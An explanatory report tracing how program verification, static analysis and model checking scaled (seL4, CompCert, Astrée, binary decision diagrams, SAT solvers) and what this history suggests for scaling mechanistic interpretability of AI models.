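# How program verification and static analysis scaled, and what their history suggests for interpretability of AI models

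## What it means for an analysis method to scale

Program verification and static analysis are overlapping branches of computer science that study what a program will do before anyone relies on it. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Static analysis examines a program's code for properties or errors without running it. Both began on programs of a few dozen lines and now handle operating-system kernels, compilers and codebases of millions of lines. Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field with a similar aim, explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its most complete results so far are for very small networks. It is not yet known whether its methods will scale to the largest AI models, and the history of software analysis is one of the few sources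 of evidence on this question.

### A short program and one of its properties

On the last day of 2008, Microsoft's Zune music players froze. The fault lay in a loop that turned a count of days, starting from 1 January 1980, into a year and a day of that year. Rushby, in *Introduction to Static Analysis for Assurance*, uses it as an opening example. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
year = 1980
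while days > 365:
    if leap(year):
        if days > 366:
            days = days - 366
            year = year + 1
    else:
        days = days - 365
        year = year + 1
```

The loop subtracts one year's worth of days at a time. On 31 December of a leap year, the count reaches exactly 366. The loop continues because 366 is more than 365, but it subtracts only when the count is more than 366, so it never ends. A hasty repair changes the inner test to `days > 365`. The loop then ends, but on the same date it subtracts 366 from 366 and produces day zero of the following year.

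Testing might miss that date because it covers only some of a program's possible runs. Rushby points out that software behaves discontinuously, so the tested cases give no sound basis for conclusions about the others. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites a fault in Amazon's DynamoDB database that extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed.

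Static analysis can cover every case at once by working with conditions instead of particular numbers. For example, it can check whether `days` ever falls below zero in the repaired loop, given any positive starting count. At the start of each pass through the loop, `days` is at least 366. One branch subtracts 366, leaving at least 0, and the other subtracts 365, leaving at least 1. So `days` never goes negative, and it is between 0 and 365 when the loop ends. The same reasoning also reveals the unwanted case where `days` reaches zero.

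Staying out of negative numbers is a narrow property. A full specification of this loop would require the final day to lie between 1 and the length of the final year, and that day plus the lengths of all the earlier years since 1980 to equal the original count. A program is functionally correct if it satisfies its full specification. Even a proof of functional correctness depends on its premises. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) note in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* that the specification may be wrong or incomplete, and that a faulty compiler can break a program whose source code is correct.

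### Why every tool gives something up

The reasoning about the loop stayed short because the program is short. In larger programs, the formulas grow with every pass through a loop, so tools resort to abstraction, which replaces exact behaviour with a simpler description that covers it. Suppose a tool records only whether `days` is negative, zero or positive. Subtracting 366 from a positive number can give a result of any sign, so the tool warns that `days` may go negative. This warning is a false alarm, meaning that the reported error cannot occur. The analysis is still sound, meaning that it never misses an error of the kind it checks for, because its description covers all the program's real behaviour as well as some that never happens.

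Better engineering reduces such losses but cannot eliminate them for all programs. In his 1951 doctoral thesis, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. The argument relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Suppose a tool could always decide whether `days` goes negative. We could take any program that never mentions `days` and add a last line setting `days` to −1. The tool would then answer "yes" exactly when the original program stops, which Turing had shown no tool can do for every program.

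Rice's theorem rules out a tool that is automatic, always finishes and always gives the exact answer, but it does not rule out a proof about one particular program. OPLSS's *Program Analysis* (2023), a set of summer-school lecture notes, summarizes this limit as a choice of two out of three. Rushby lists five properties, of which a tool can have at most four: no missed errors, no false alarms, automation, unrestricted memory structures and a final answer.

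Tools differ in what they give up. Proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean give up automation, because skilled people must write the proofs that the software checks. Analysers built on abstraction usually stay automatic and sound but lose precision. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues, 2003) describes Astrée, an analyser that gave up generality. Its designers fitted it to one family of control programs, which use no recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and reduced false alarms to few or none. Commercial bug finders such as Coverity give up soundness and also allow some false alarms.

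How much a false alarm matters depends on who receives it. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a 5% false alarm rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would leave several person-years of manual proof for anyone who needed to rule out every error. In everyday bug finding, as *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) explains, developers take a tool's reports seriously only if few of them are false, so the tool does better to miss some errors than to report many false ones.

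### Looking inside a neural network

A trained neural network is also a program, but developers don't write the part that matters most, its parameters. They design a training procedure that sets the parameters, which number in the billions in a large language model and come without variable names, comments or a specification. As the network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. An obvious first step is to ask what each unit, or neuron, responds to, but this often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers moved from neurons to features for this reason. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that stands for something a person can name.

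Refusal is a well-studied case. Chat models learn to decline harmful requests, and researchers found a direction in their activations associated with declining. Shifting the activations along this direction steers the model towards refusing or complying, depending on which way they are shifted. Barez and colleagues caution that although this direction can be used to influence refusal, the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms that nobody has identified.

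To find features without deciding beforehand what to look for, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many. Write *h* for a list of *d* activations. The first half of the autoencoder converts *h* into a longer list *z* of feature strengths, often many times *d* in length, and the second half converts *z* back into an approximation *ĥ*. Training minimises

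‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the absolute values of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A person or another model then names each feature from the texts that activate it most. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis for large language models.

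A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. Researchers usually find circuits by replacing one component's activation with the value it takes on a different input and measuring how much the output changes.

### Size, strength and cost

The word "scale" conflates three quantities: the size of the program or model, in lines of code or parameters; the strength of the property that the analysis shows; and the amount of skilled labour and computing that the analysis requires.

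Astrée has handled far more code than the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, but it checked for less. Blanchet and colleagues ran Astrée on programs of up to 132,000 lines of C, whereas Huang and colleagues put seL4 at a little over 10,000 lines and 31.2 person-years. Astrée checked only for run-time errors, such as division by zero or reading past the end of an array. It can derive these checks from the code itself, so its users don't have to write a specification. But a program could pass every check and still send the wrong command to an aircraft's controls. The seL4 proof covers functional correctness and security.

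Line counts can also overstate how much of a project was verified. Quark, a web browser in the same survey, has 976,000 lines and took 0.83 person-years of effort. Only security was verified, and a browser can contain a lot of code that the proofs don't cover, so the line count doesn't measure how much was proved.

This contrast is starker in interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. The autoencoder had captured only part of what GPT-4 computes. Researchers have, however, worked out in detail the algorithm that a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) learned for modular addition,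 the arithmetic of clock faces. The small model represents numbers as waves of several frequencies, which turns addition into rotation around a circle.

The strength of an analysis also depends on the range of inputs it covers. Sharkey and colleagues observe that watching for one kind of behaviour may require understanding a model only on a narrow set of tasks, while formal verification could require understanding it on the entire range. Most circuit-finding methods are even narrower because they explain the choice of a single token, which is a word or part of a word. Behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to trace.

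*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) points out that finding circuits by intervention is hard to scale because it takes one experiment for each candidate connection, so the number of experiments rises with the number of components. Moving from a few hundred coarse components to a dictionary of millions of features makes the parts easier to read, but the search then takes far more computation, even if the model stays the same size.

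### Five levels of result

Neither field has an agreed scale for comparing results as different as these, so this report uses its own classification, given below, to compare the two fields.

| Level | What the analysis achieves on an artifact |
|---|---|
| 1 | It runs |
| 2 | It yields findings people act on |
| 3 | It explains a chosen behaviour and passes a test |
| 4 | It accounts for most of the computation |
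| 5 | It supports a guarantee over a stated set of inputs |

Many methods run out of time or memory before they reach level 1. General-purpose analysers had reached it on large industrial programs before Astrée, but they raised too many false alarms for verifying those programs. The GPT-4 autoencoder, considered only as a reconstruction of the model's activations, also reaches level 1.

The test for level 2 is whether people use the method. Facebook put RacerD into production to detect data races, which are faults where two parts of a program touch the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. Although RacerD can miss races and report false ones, *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (2018) reports that it has had significant industrial impact. The paper also proves that, under stated assumptions, the races reported by a close variant of RacerD are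 real. In interpretability, researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing system, and taught them to leading grandmasters. Sharkey and colleagues give this as an example of learning from a network's internals.

An explanation reaches level 3 when it survives an attempt to show it wrong. Rushby describes tools that check a warning by computing an input that should trigger the error and running the program on it. The tools discard warnings they cannot reproduce. The counterpart in a language model is a test of the circuit for indirect objects. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", and researchers isolated a set of components that performs this task. The circuit passes if those components recover the model's performance on a collection of such sentences. This is one measure of faithfulness,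 the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. It is incomplete because a circuit can capture one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

The modular-addition network is the interpretability example for level 4. In software, the nearest equivalent is a full set of contracts, which state what each routine requires and what it guarantees. A contract for a square-root routine might require an input *x* of at least zero and guarantee a non-negative result whose square differs from *x* by no more than a chosen margin. EiffelBase2, a library of data structures, has such contracts for every routine, and together they describe nearly everything the library is meant to do.

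EiffelBase2 reaches level 5 through proof, which Huang and colleagues report took six person-years for 9,370 lines. Astrée also reaches level 5, but it proves a far weaker property and has no account of what the program is for, so a level means little unless the property is stated with it. Interpretability's examples at this level are tiny. Researchers have proved bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task, and Sharkey and colleagues note that even this was difficult. In late 2026 Barez and colleagues still saw a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety.

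A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. If reaching a frontier model means reaching level 1, interpretability did so in 2024 with GPT-4. That same year, Anthropic extracted features from its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The open question is which level interpretability will reach, on which model, and by when.

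## Proving kernels and compilers correct with proof assistants

The strongest results in software verification are level 5 proofs of functional correctness, and the best-known of these were made with proof assistants. Researchers took about forty years to progress from proofs about loops of a few lines to a proof about a complete operating-system kernel, and such proofs still require a lot of skilled labour.

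### Hoare triples and invariants

Correctness proofs go back at least to the 1960s, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, which cites a 1967 paper by Robert Floyd. Floyd attached logical conditions to points in a program's flowchart and proved that each condition follows from the ones before it. In 1969 Tony Hoare turned this idea into rules that apply directly to program text. The basic statement of Hoare logic is a triple,

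{*P*} *C* {*Q*}

which means that if condition *P* holds before program *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then condition *Q* holds afterwards. For example, if *x* is 3 before the instruction `x = x + 1`, then *x* is 4 after it.

Loops are harder because the number of passes is usually unknown in advance. Hoare's rule for loops relies on an invariant, a condition that is true before the first pass and stays true after every pass. The loop below, close to an example in Hoare's paper, divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction. Both are whole numbers, with *x* at least 0 and *y* at least 1. At the start, *r* equals *x* and *q* equals 0.

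```
while r >= y:
    r = r - y
    q = q + 1
```

At the end, *q* should be the quotient and *r* the remainder, so that *x* = *qy* + *r* and 0 ≤ *r* < *y*. A suitable invariant is *x* = *qy* + *r* and *r* ≥ 0. It holds at the start because *x* = 0·*y* + *x*. Each pass replaces *r* with *r* − *y* and *q* with *q* + 1, and since (*q* + 1)*y* + (*r* − *y*) = *qy* + *r*, the total still equals *x*. The new *r* cannot be negative because the body runs only when *r* ≥ *y*. When the loop ends, *r* < *y*, which completes the proof for every permitted *x* and *y*.

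A triple covers only runs that finish, so termination needs a separate argument. Here *r* falls by at least 1 on each pass and never drops below zero, so the loop must end. The original, faulty Zune loop satisfies its triple, because if `days` is at least 1 at the start, it is between 1 and 365 whenever the loop ends. But on 31 December of a leap year the loop never ends, so the player freezes.

Finding an invariant takes insight, but checking one is mostly routine algebra. James King's 1969 doctoral thesis described a program that did the checking for small programs on whole numbers. A person supplied the invariants, and the verifier derived the formulas and tried to prove them. A decade later, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) reported that the largest verification tasks were still single algorithms, such as finding a greatest common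 divisor.

### From KIT to CompCert

Researchers tried to verify operating systems early because the kernel has full control of the hardware, so one fault in it can damage everything else. Two pioneering projects, UCLA Secure Unix and PSOS, did not get far beyond writing specifications, as Klein recounts in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*. The first proof about a kernel's actual code came in the late 1980s with William Bevier's KIT, a very simple kernel of a few hundred lines of assembly language that isolated a fixed set of tasks from one another. In the same period Computational Logic Inc., a company in Texas, linked proofs about a small compiler, an assembler and a microprocessor design, so that a theorem about a source program could also apply to its compiled code running on the hardware. The linked system was known as the CLI stack.

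A faulty compiler can produce code that lacks the properties proved about its source. As Xavier Leroy has observed, proving compilers correct is an old idea that took a long time to scale to realistic compilers. His own compiler, CompCert, translates a large subset of C into machine-level code. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, he explains that Coq (now Rocq) was used both to write the compiler and to prove it correct. The proof guarantees that safety properties proved about the source code also hold for the compiled code.

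CompCert passes each program through nine intermediate languages on its way from C to assembly. One step assigns variables to processor registers, and another lays out the memory that each function uses. Leroy's team could prove that each step preserves the program's meaning and then combine the results, without having to relate C to assembly in a single argument. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, put the compiler and its proof at 50,000 lines of Coq and four person-years. By 2018, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, the two had reached about 100,000 lines and six person-years, and Airbus was among CompCert's users.

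Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) independently tested CompCert and other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random valid C programs. If a program prints different results when compiled with two different compilers, at least one of the compilers is wrong. Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point, including CompCert, whose wrong-code errors were in parts that the proof did not then cover. The early 2011 version of CompCert was the only compiler in the study in which they found no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing.

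CompCert still has unverified parts, including those that assemble and link the final program. Huang and colleagues also note that the developers of HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, compile it with the unverified compiler GCC because the resulting code runs faster than CompCert's.

### Refinement in the seL4 proof

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the few services that need full hardware privileges, such as switching between threads and passing messages. Device drivers and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed the proof of its functional correctness in 2009. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the verified part as 7,500 lines of C.

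The proof works by refinement, which means showing that a more abstract description of a system allows every behavior that a detailed description allows. The *seL4* paper describes three levels of detail, which differ, for example, in how they specify the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which thread runs next.

1. The abstract specification describes what the kernel does. Its scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread.
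2. The executable specification describes how the kernel does it. Its scheduler searches a set of queues in order of priority and gives each thread a slice of time.
3. The C code carries out the same search with pointers and arrays, arranged for speed.

To connect two levels, the team defined a relation *R* that pairs each detailed state *s* with the abstract states σ that it represents. For the scheduler, *R* might require the queues to contain exactly the threads that the abstract state lists as ready. The team then had to prove the following for every possible step of the kernel:

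if *R*(σ, *s*) holds and *s* can lead to *s*′, then σ can lead to some σ′ for which *R*(σ′, *s*′) holds.

If the two levels match at the start, they still match after one step, and so after any number of steps. The relation plays the same role as the invariant in the division loop. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

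Most of the work went into proving invariants. For example, the scheduler's queues duplicate information stored in each thread, so the team had to prove that the two copies always agree. The proof had to cover even code unrelated to scheduling, because a stray pointer anywhere in the kernel could corrupt a queue. The team proved about 80 invariants on the executable specification. In the refinement from the abstract to the executable specification, proving invariants took 80% of the effort and matching steps took the other 20%.

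The finished theorem rules out whole classes of faults, including buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and system calls that never return. It holds no matter what the programs running on the kernel do, because the model lets them change any memory they can access. Proving the C code against the executable specification also exposed 144 bugs in the C, beyond the 16 that testing, early use and static analysis had already found.

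The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were correct. It covered only a single processor, and part of the argument about memory management was informal. Later work extended the proof to the compiled binary, which removed the need to trust the compiler. Klein, Andronick and colleagues acknowledge in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the model still leaves out caches, the boot process and the time operations take. The proof therefore cannot rule out an attacker inferring secrets from timing.

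### What a million lines would cost

The 2009 proof was about 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years. (Huang and colleagues' figure of 31.2 person-years is for an entry that also lists security.) The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, so 20 person-years works out to about half a working day per line. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

Klein estimated a cost of $700 a line for the whole project and less than $350 a line for the work on the kernel alone. At those rates, a million lines would cost between $350 million and $700 million. Klein quotes $1,000 a line for a conventional high-level security certification, which gives less assurance.

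The labour figure is debatable even for seL4. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and the team expected a similar kernel to need only 6. The blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025) complains that researchers keep citing the 20 person-years. It adds that people wrote 165,000 of the 200,000 lines and the rest were generated automatically.

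A more serious weakness is the assumption that effort grows in proportion to code. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large software proofs and found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proved. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, found that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Klein and colleagues found that specifications grow in proportion to code across seL4's system calls.

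Taken together, these results suggest that effort grows with the square of the amount of code. There is an intuitive reason for this: a larger program has more invariants to preserve and also more code that could break each of them. If *L* is the number of lines and seL4 sets the scale, the effort in person-years is

*E* = 20 × (*L* / 8,700)²

For a million lines, this gives about 264,000 person-years. But if the system divides into *k* equal parts that can be verified independently, each part takes 1/*k*² of that effort, so the total is divided by *k*. With 115 parts, each about the size of seL4, the total is 2,300 person-years, which matches the linear estimate. The linear estimate is therefore equivalent to treating a million-line system as 115 separate kernels whose proofs never interact. With 1,150 smaller parts, the total would be only 230 person-years.

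These figures illustrate how much depends on modularity and are not forecasts. microkerneldude cautions that the specifications of the parts usually add up to more than the specification of the whole, and that joining the proofs takes further work. The quadratic pattern comes from individual lemmas, and its strength varied widely between projects. Klein and colleagues had to discount parts of statements that the proofs never used. They also cite a broader study of about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs. The pattern fitted only about 50 of these well, although software proofs were prominent among those 50.

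A much larger project provides a rough check on the quadratic formula. Between 1989 and 1993, analysts compared 150,000 lines of reactor-protection code for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station with its specification. Huang and colleagues put the effort at 250 person-years, or 1.7 per thousand lines, compared with 2.3 for seL4. The formula would have predicted nearly 6,000 person-years. The analysts started with procedures that call no others and worked upwards, which may explain why the effort per line did not rise. They used a different kind of tool from the seL4 team, so the two guarantees are not equivalent.

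seL4 may in fact be an unusually expensive case. Microkernels lack the modularity and internal abstractions that help proofs scale, and Klein expected ordinary application code to be easier. Even so, Klein judged full functional correctness for millions of lines infeasible at the time. Whether neural networks divide into parts that people can analyse separately is similarly important for interpretability.

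The effort per line also depends on how much the specification requires. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, a weak specification might require only that the result be in increasing order and have the right length, but a function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it. If the specification also required every number in the result to occur in the original list, the function could still turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. A full specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. The sorting code is the same under each specification, but each stronger specification takes a longer proof.

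The blog post's figures for four verified systems, in thousands of lines, show how much the proportions vary:

| System | Code | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 |

seL4 has the longest specification as well as the longest proof. Ironclad's proof is much shorter partly because its developers relied on an automatic prover. A lower ratio of proof to code is therefore poor evidence that verification has become more efficient.

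### Keeping the proof up to date

The seL4 proofs grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015. By 2022 they had passed a million, as Andronick (2022) reports in *The seL4 Verification Journey*. The kernel itself stayed at around 10,000 lines of C, so the project scaled up by proving more about a small program. The added proofs covered the compiled binary, system start-up and security properties, and extended the guarantees to more types of processor.

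Refinement reduced the work for some of the additions because the team could prove security properties about the abstract specification and then transfer them to the code. Klein and colleagues found this much faster than reasoning about the code directly.

Changing the kernel takes further proof work because it can invalidate existing proofs. The *seL4* paper reports that small, local optimisations were always easy to re-verify. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and build, and less than a person-week to prove. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to re-verify. The re-verification took about 32% as much effort as had already gone into the proof.

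The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much work re-verification will take. A faster way of replying to messages affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke important invariants about access rights. Repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17% of the original effort. Huang and colleagues conclude that re-verification can take 90% less effort than the first proof, which is too optimistic for these two larger changes.

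In 2015 Gerwin Klein told the seL4 mailing list that updating the proof was significant work but that the team expected to keep up. Developers tried new features without verifying them, and some of these stayed on an experimental branch for a long time. The proof work therefore delays adding features to the verified kernel, even when they already work.

### The objection of 1979

Long before these systems existed, De Millo and colleagues argued that program verification was bound to fail. Part of their argument was that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read its proof, retell it, generalise it and use it. In one of their examples, a proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. Proofs about programs, they argued, are too long and dull for anyone to read, so people would have to accept them on faith.

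De Millo and colleagues also rejected the hope that verification would scale. Supporters of verification reasoned that large systems consist of small algorithms, so a large proof could be the sum of many small ones. De Millo and colleagues replied that real systems are full of patches and special cases, and that their specifications can be as long as the programs and change daily or hourly. They saw no reason to think that a proof would carry over to a program that differed by a single line. They added that nobody had yet verified a working system.

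They were right that nobody would read the proofs. Klein writes that the seL4 proof was too large for any one team member to keep fully in mind, but nobody has to, because a machine checks it. The part of Isabelle that checks proofs is small, and the seL4 team estimated that a separate checker would need only a few hundred lines of code. People still have to read the specification and the assumptions, which are far shorter than the proof. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, recall W. D. Maurer's 1979 comparison to programmers, who don't read the machine code a compiler produces because they trust the compiler. The four-colour theorem itself now has a machine-checked proof of about 60,000 lines.

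The computer scientist Leslie Lamport thought the 1979 paper had set up a false choice. In his *Letter to the Editor*, he credited it with some excellent observations but objected that it contrasted sensible engineers who ignored verification with only the most naive supporters of verification. He conceded that there were quite a few such supporters.

Mechanical checking cannot establish that a specification matches what people want. De Millo and colleagues stressed that the step from an informal need to a formal statement must itself be informal, and Asperti and colleagues accept that this step needs its own review. Reviewers later found several bugs in Ironclad's specifications. CoCon, a verified system for managing conference papers, had a fault in its web interface, outside the proof, that could have exposed private information.

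The objection about scaling has held up less well. seL4 and CompCert are working systems, and their proofs survived many changes. De Millo and colleagues had imagined a 20,000-line proof for a 300-line program, which is about 67 lines of proof per line of code, while seL4 needed about 23. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on Lipton's own blog, quoted the Csmith researchers' favourable findings about CompCert. But the warning about maintenance was partly right, since a small change to seL4 could still take a person-year.

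### How many verified systems are in use

Huang and colleagues searched for systems that were both formally verified and deployed. They selected 32 of the 65 candidates they had identified by October 2021, before AI began to write many such proofs. They counted any publicly available system as deployed, even CoSMed, a prototype social-media platform with no community of users. The systems with substantial use included CompCert, HACL* and the control software for an airport shuttle at Roissy, near Paris.

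The survey shows that new projects started at a nearly constant rate from 2005 onwards. Most produced system software, such as compilers and kernels, or safety-critical software for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. The researchers found no application with a verified graphical interface, apart from research prototypes. This fits the 1979 paper's point that interfaces and error messages make up much of ordinary software and are especially hard to specify.

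Of the 32 teams, 22 relied on some unverified component and 14 reported performance problems, either in the finished system or in the verification process. Seven said an average developer would find their methods difficult. According to Huang and colleagues, the main obstacle to wider use is that every project needs experts. They also found that a large share of the projects they first considered were research efforts that their developers abandoned at or soon after completion.

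## Checking every state of a system automatically

Model checking replaces hand-written invariants and proofs with a program that searches every state a system can reach and checks each one against the specification. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson proposed the method in the United States in the early 1980s, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently proposed essentially the same one in France.

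Suppose two computers share a printer, and each computer is idle, waiting or printing. Together they have 3 × 3 = 9 possible states, and the system's rules determine which state can follow which. A model checker starts with both computers idle, adds every state that can come next, and repeats this until no new states appear. If it reaches the state in which both are printing, it reports the steps that led there, called a counterexample. Otherwise, the two computers can never print at the same time. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis note in *Model Checking* that some people use model checkers only to get counterexamples, because they are so helpful in debugging.

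Engineers write the specification in temporal logic, which can express statements about the order of events, such as "a computer that is waiting will eventually print". For a widely used version of this logic, the time needed to check a system grows only in proportion to the number of states and the length of the specification.

The difficulty is the number of states. Twenty computers sharing the printer would have 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion. Each added bit of memory doubles the count, so a system with *n* bits can have 2*ⁿ* states. Researchers call this growth the state explosion problem. Around 1990, checkers that listed states one by one could handle at most about 10⁸ states, fewer than a system with 27 bits can have.

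### Binary decision diagrams

A checker can avoid listing states one by one if it can describe whole sets of them compactly. Bryant showed how to do this with binary decision diagrams in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986). Such a diagram represents a function whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Each node tests one input and has a branch for each value, and every path from the top ends at the function's value. All paths test the inputs in the same order. The algorithm merges identical parts and deletes any test whose two branches lead to the same place. For a given order, each function then has exactly one diagram, so a checker can tell whether two functions are equal just by comparing their diagrams.

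The order of the inputs can matter enormously. Bryant's example is a function of six inputs that equals 1 if both members of at least one pair are 1:

*f* = *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄ + *x*₅*x*₆

Here + means "or". Suppose the diagram tests the inputs in the order *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, so that partners are next to each other. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are not both 1, their exact values no longer matter, so all the paths for those values can merge before the test of *x*₃. The diagram then needs only one node per input and the two end nodes, eight in total.

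Now suppose the diagram tests *x*₁, *x*₃ and *x*₅ before any of their partners. After three tests there are eight possible combinations, and each one leaves a different function of the remaining inputs, so none of these paths can merge yet. The six levels need 1, 2, 4, 4, 2 and 1 nodes, and the two end nodes bring the total to 16. For *n* pairs, the good order needs 2*n* + 2 nodes and the bad one needs 2*ⁿ*⁺¹.

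| Pairs | Partners together | Partners apart |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 22 | 2,048 |
| 32 | 66 | 8,589,934,592 |

In 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that these diagrams could make model checking far more powerful. If a state is a row of bits, a set of states can be written as a function that equals 1 for the states in the set. A second function, of the current and next states, describes the system's possible steps. With both functions stored as diagrams, the checker can find every state that can follow those in a set in one operation. It adds these states to the set and repeats until the set stops growing, which is easy to detect because equal sets have identical diagrams.

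Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) used this method in *Symbolic Model Checking* to verify systems with more than 10²⁰ states. Their examples were simple processor pipelines that read two numbers from registers, combined them and wrote back the result. A version with 12-bit registers had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. For an 8-bit version, the diagram of possible steps had 42,000 nodes, and verification took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time.

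Even a small system can have this many states. 10²⁰ is about 2⁶⁶, so 66 bits of memory, just over two 32-bit registers, can produce that many. Later refinements raised the record above 10¹²⁰ states, which about 50 bytes of memory can produce.

The pipelines suited the method because bits in different positions interacted little. Burch and colleagues tested all the variables for one bit position before moving to the next, and only a few control and carry signals passed between positions. The diagram therefore grew in proportion to the width of the registers. But in multiplication, every bit of one number can affect how every bit of the other contributes to the result. Bryant proved that a multiplier's diagrams grow exponentially whatever order the variables are tested in. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, a set of teaching notes, gives 40,563,945 nodes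 for the outputs of a 16-bit multiplier.

### Bounded model checking and SAT solvers

Bounded model checking, which Armin Biere and colleagues introduced in the late 1990s, asks a narrower question: can the system reach a bad state within *k* steps? If *I* describes the starting states, *R* the possible steps and *B* the bad states, the question becomes whether any values satisfy

*I*(*s*₀) ∧ *R*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *R*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (*B*(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ *B*(*s*ₖ))

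where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Take a two-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 1 at each step, and let 3 be the bad state. The formula has no solution for *k* = 1 or *k* = 2. For *k* = 3 it has one, and the values of *s*₀ to *s*₃ spell out the counterexample 0, 1, 2, 3.

Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Solvers take the formula as a list of clauses, each of which offers alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Here is a tiny example with four true-or-false variables:

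1. not *b*, or *c*
2. not *a*, or not *c*, or *d*
3. not *a*, or not *c*, or not *d*

The solver might begin by guessing that *a* is true, which forces nothing else. It then guesses that *b* is true. Clause 1 now has only one alternative left, so *c* must be true. With *a* and *c* both true, clause 2 requires *d* to be true and clause 3 requires it to be false, a contradiction. Following forced choices like this is called unit propagation.

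Solvers of the early 1990s would have undone the last guess and tried *b* false. A modern solver first finds the cause of the contradiction. Clauses 2 and 3 clash whenever *a* and *c* are both true, whatever *b* is, so the solver adds the clause "not *a*, or not *c*", a step called clause learning. With *a* still true, the new clause makes *c* false, clause 1 then makes *b* false, and all the clauses hold for either value of *d*. In a formula with thousands of other variables, an older solver could run into the same clash repeatedly in different parts of the search, but the learned clause rules it out in all of them.

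Emerson and colleagues describe a circuit with 9,510 latches, which are one-bit memory cells, and 9,499 inputs. Its formula had 4 million variables and 12 million clauses, yet the solver took only 69 seconds to find a bug that appears after 37 steps. Finding no bug within *k* steps doesn't prove the system is correct, because a longer run might fail. A proof needs either a *k* large enough to cover every reachable state, which is hard to compute, or a further argument such as induction.

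### Better algorithms and faster computers

Computers became much faster while SAT solvers were improving. To separate the two effects, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran old and new solvers on both a computer from 1999 and one from 2019 (*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, 2020). They gave each solver 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the three solvers in each group solved on average.

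| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

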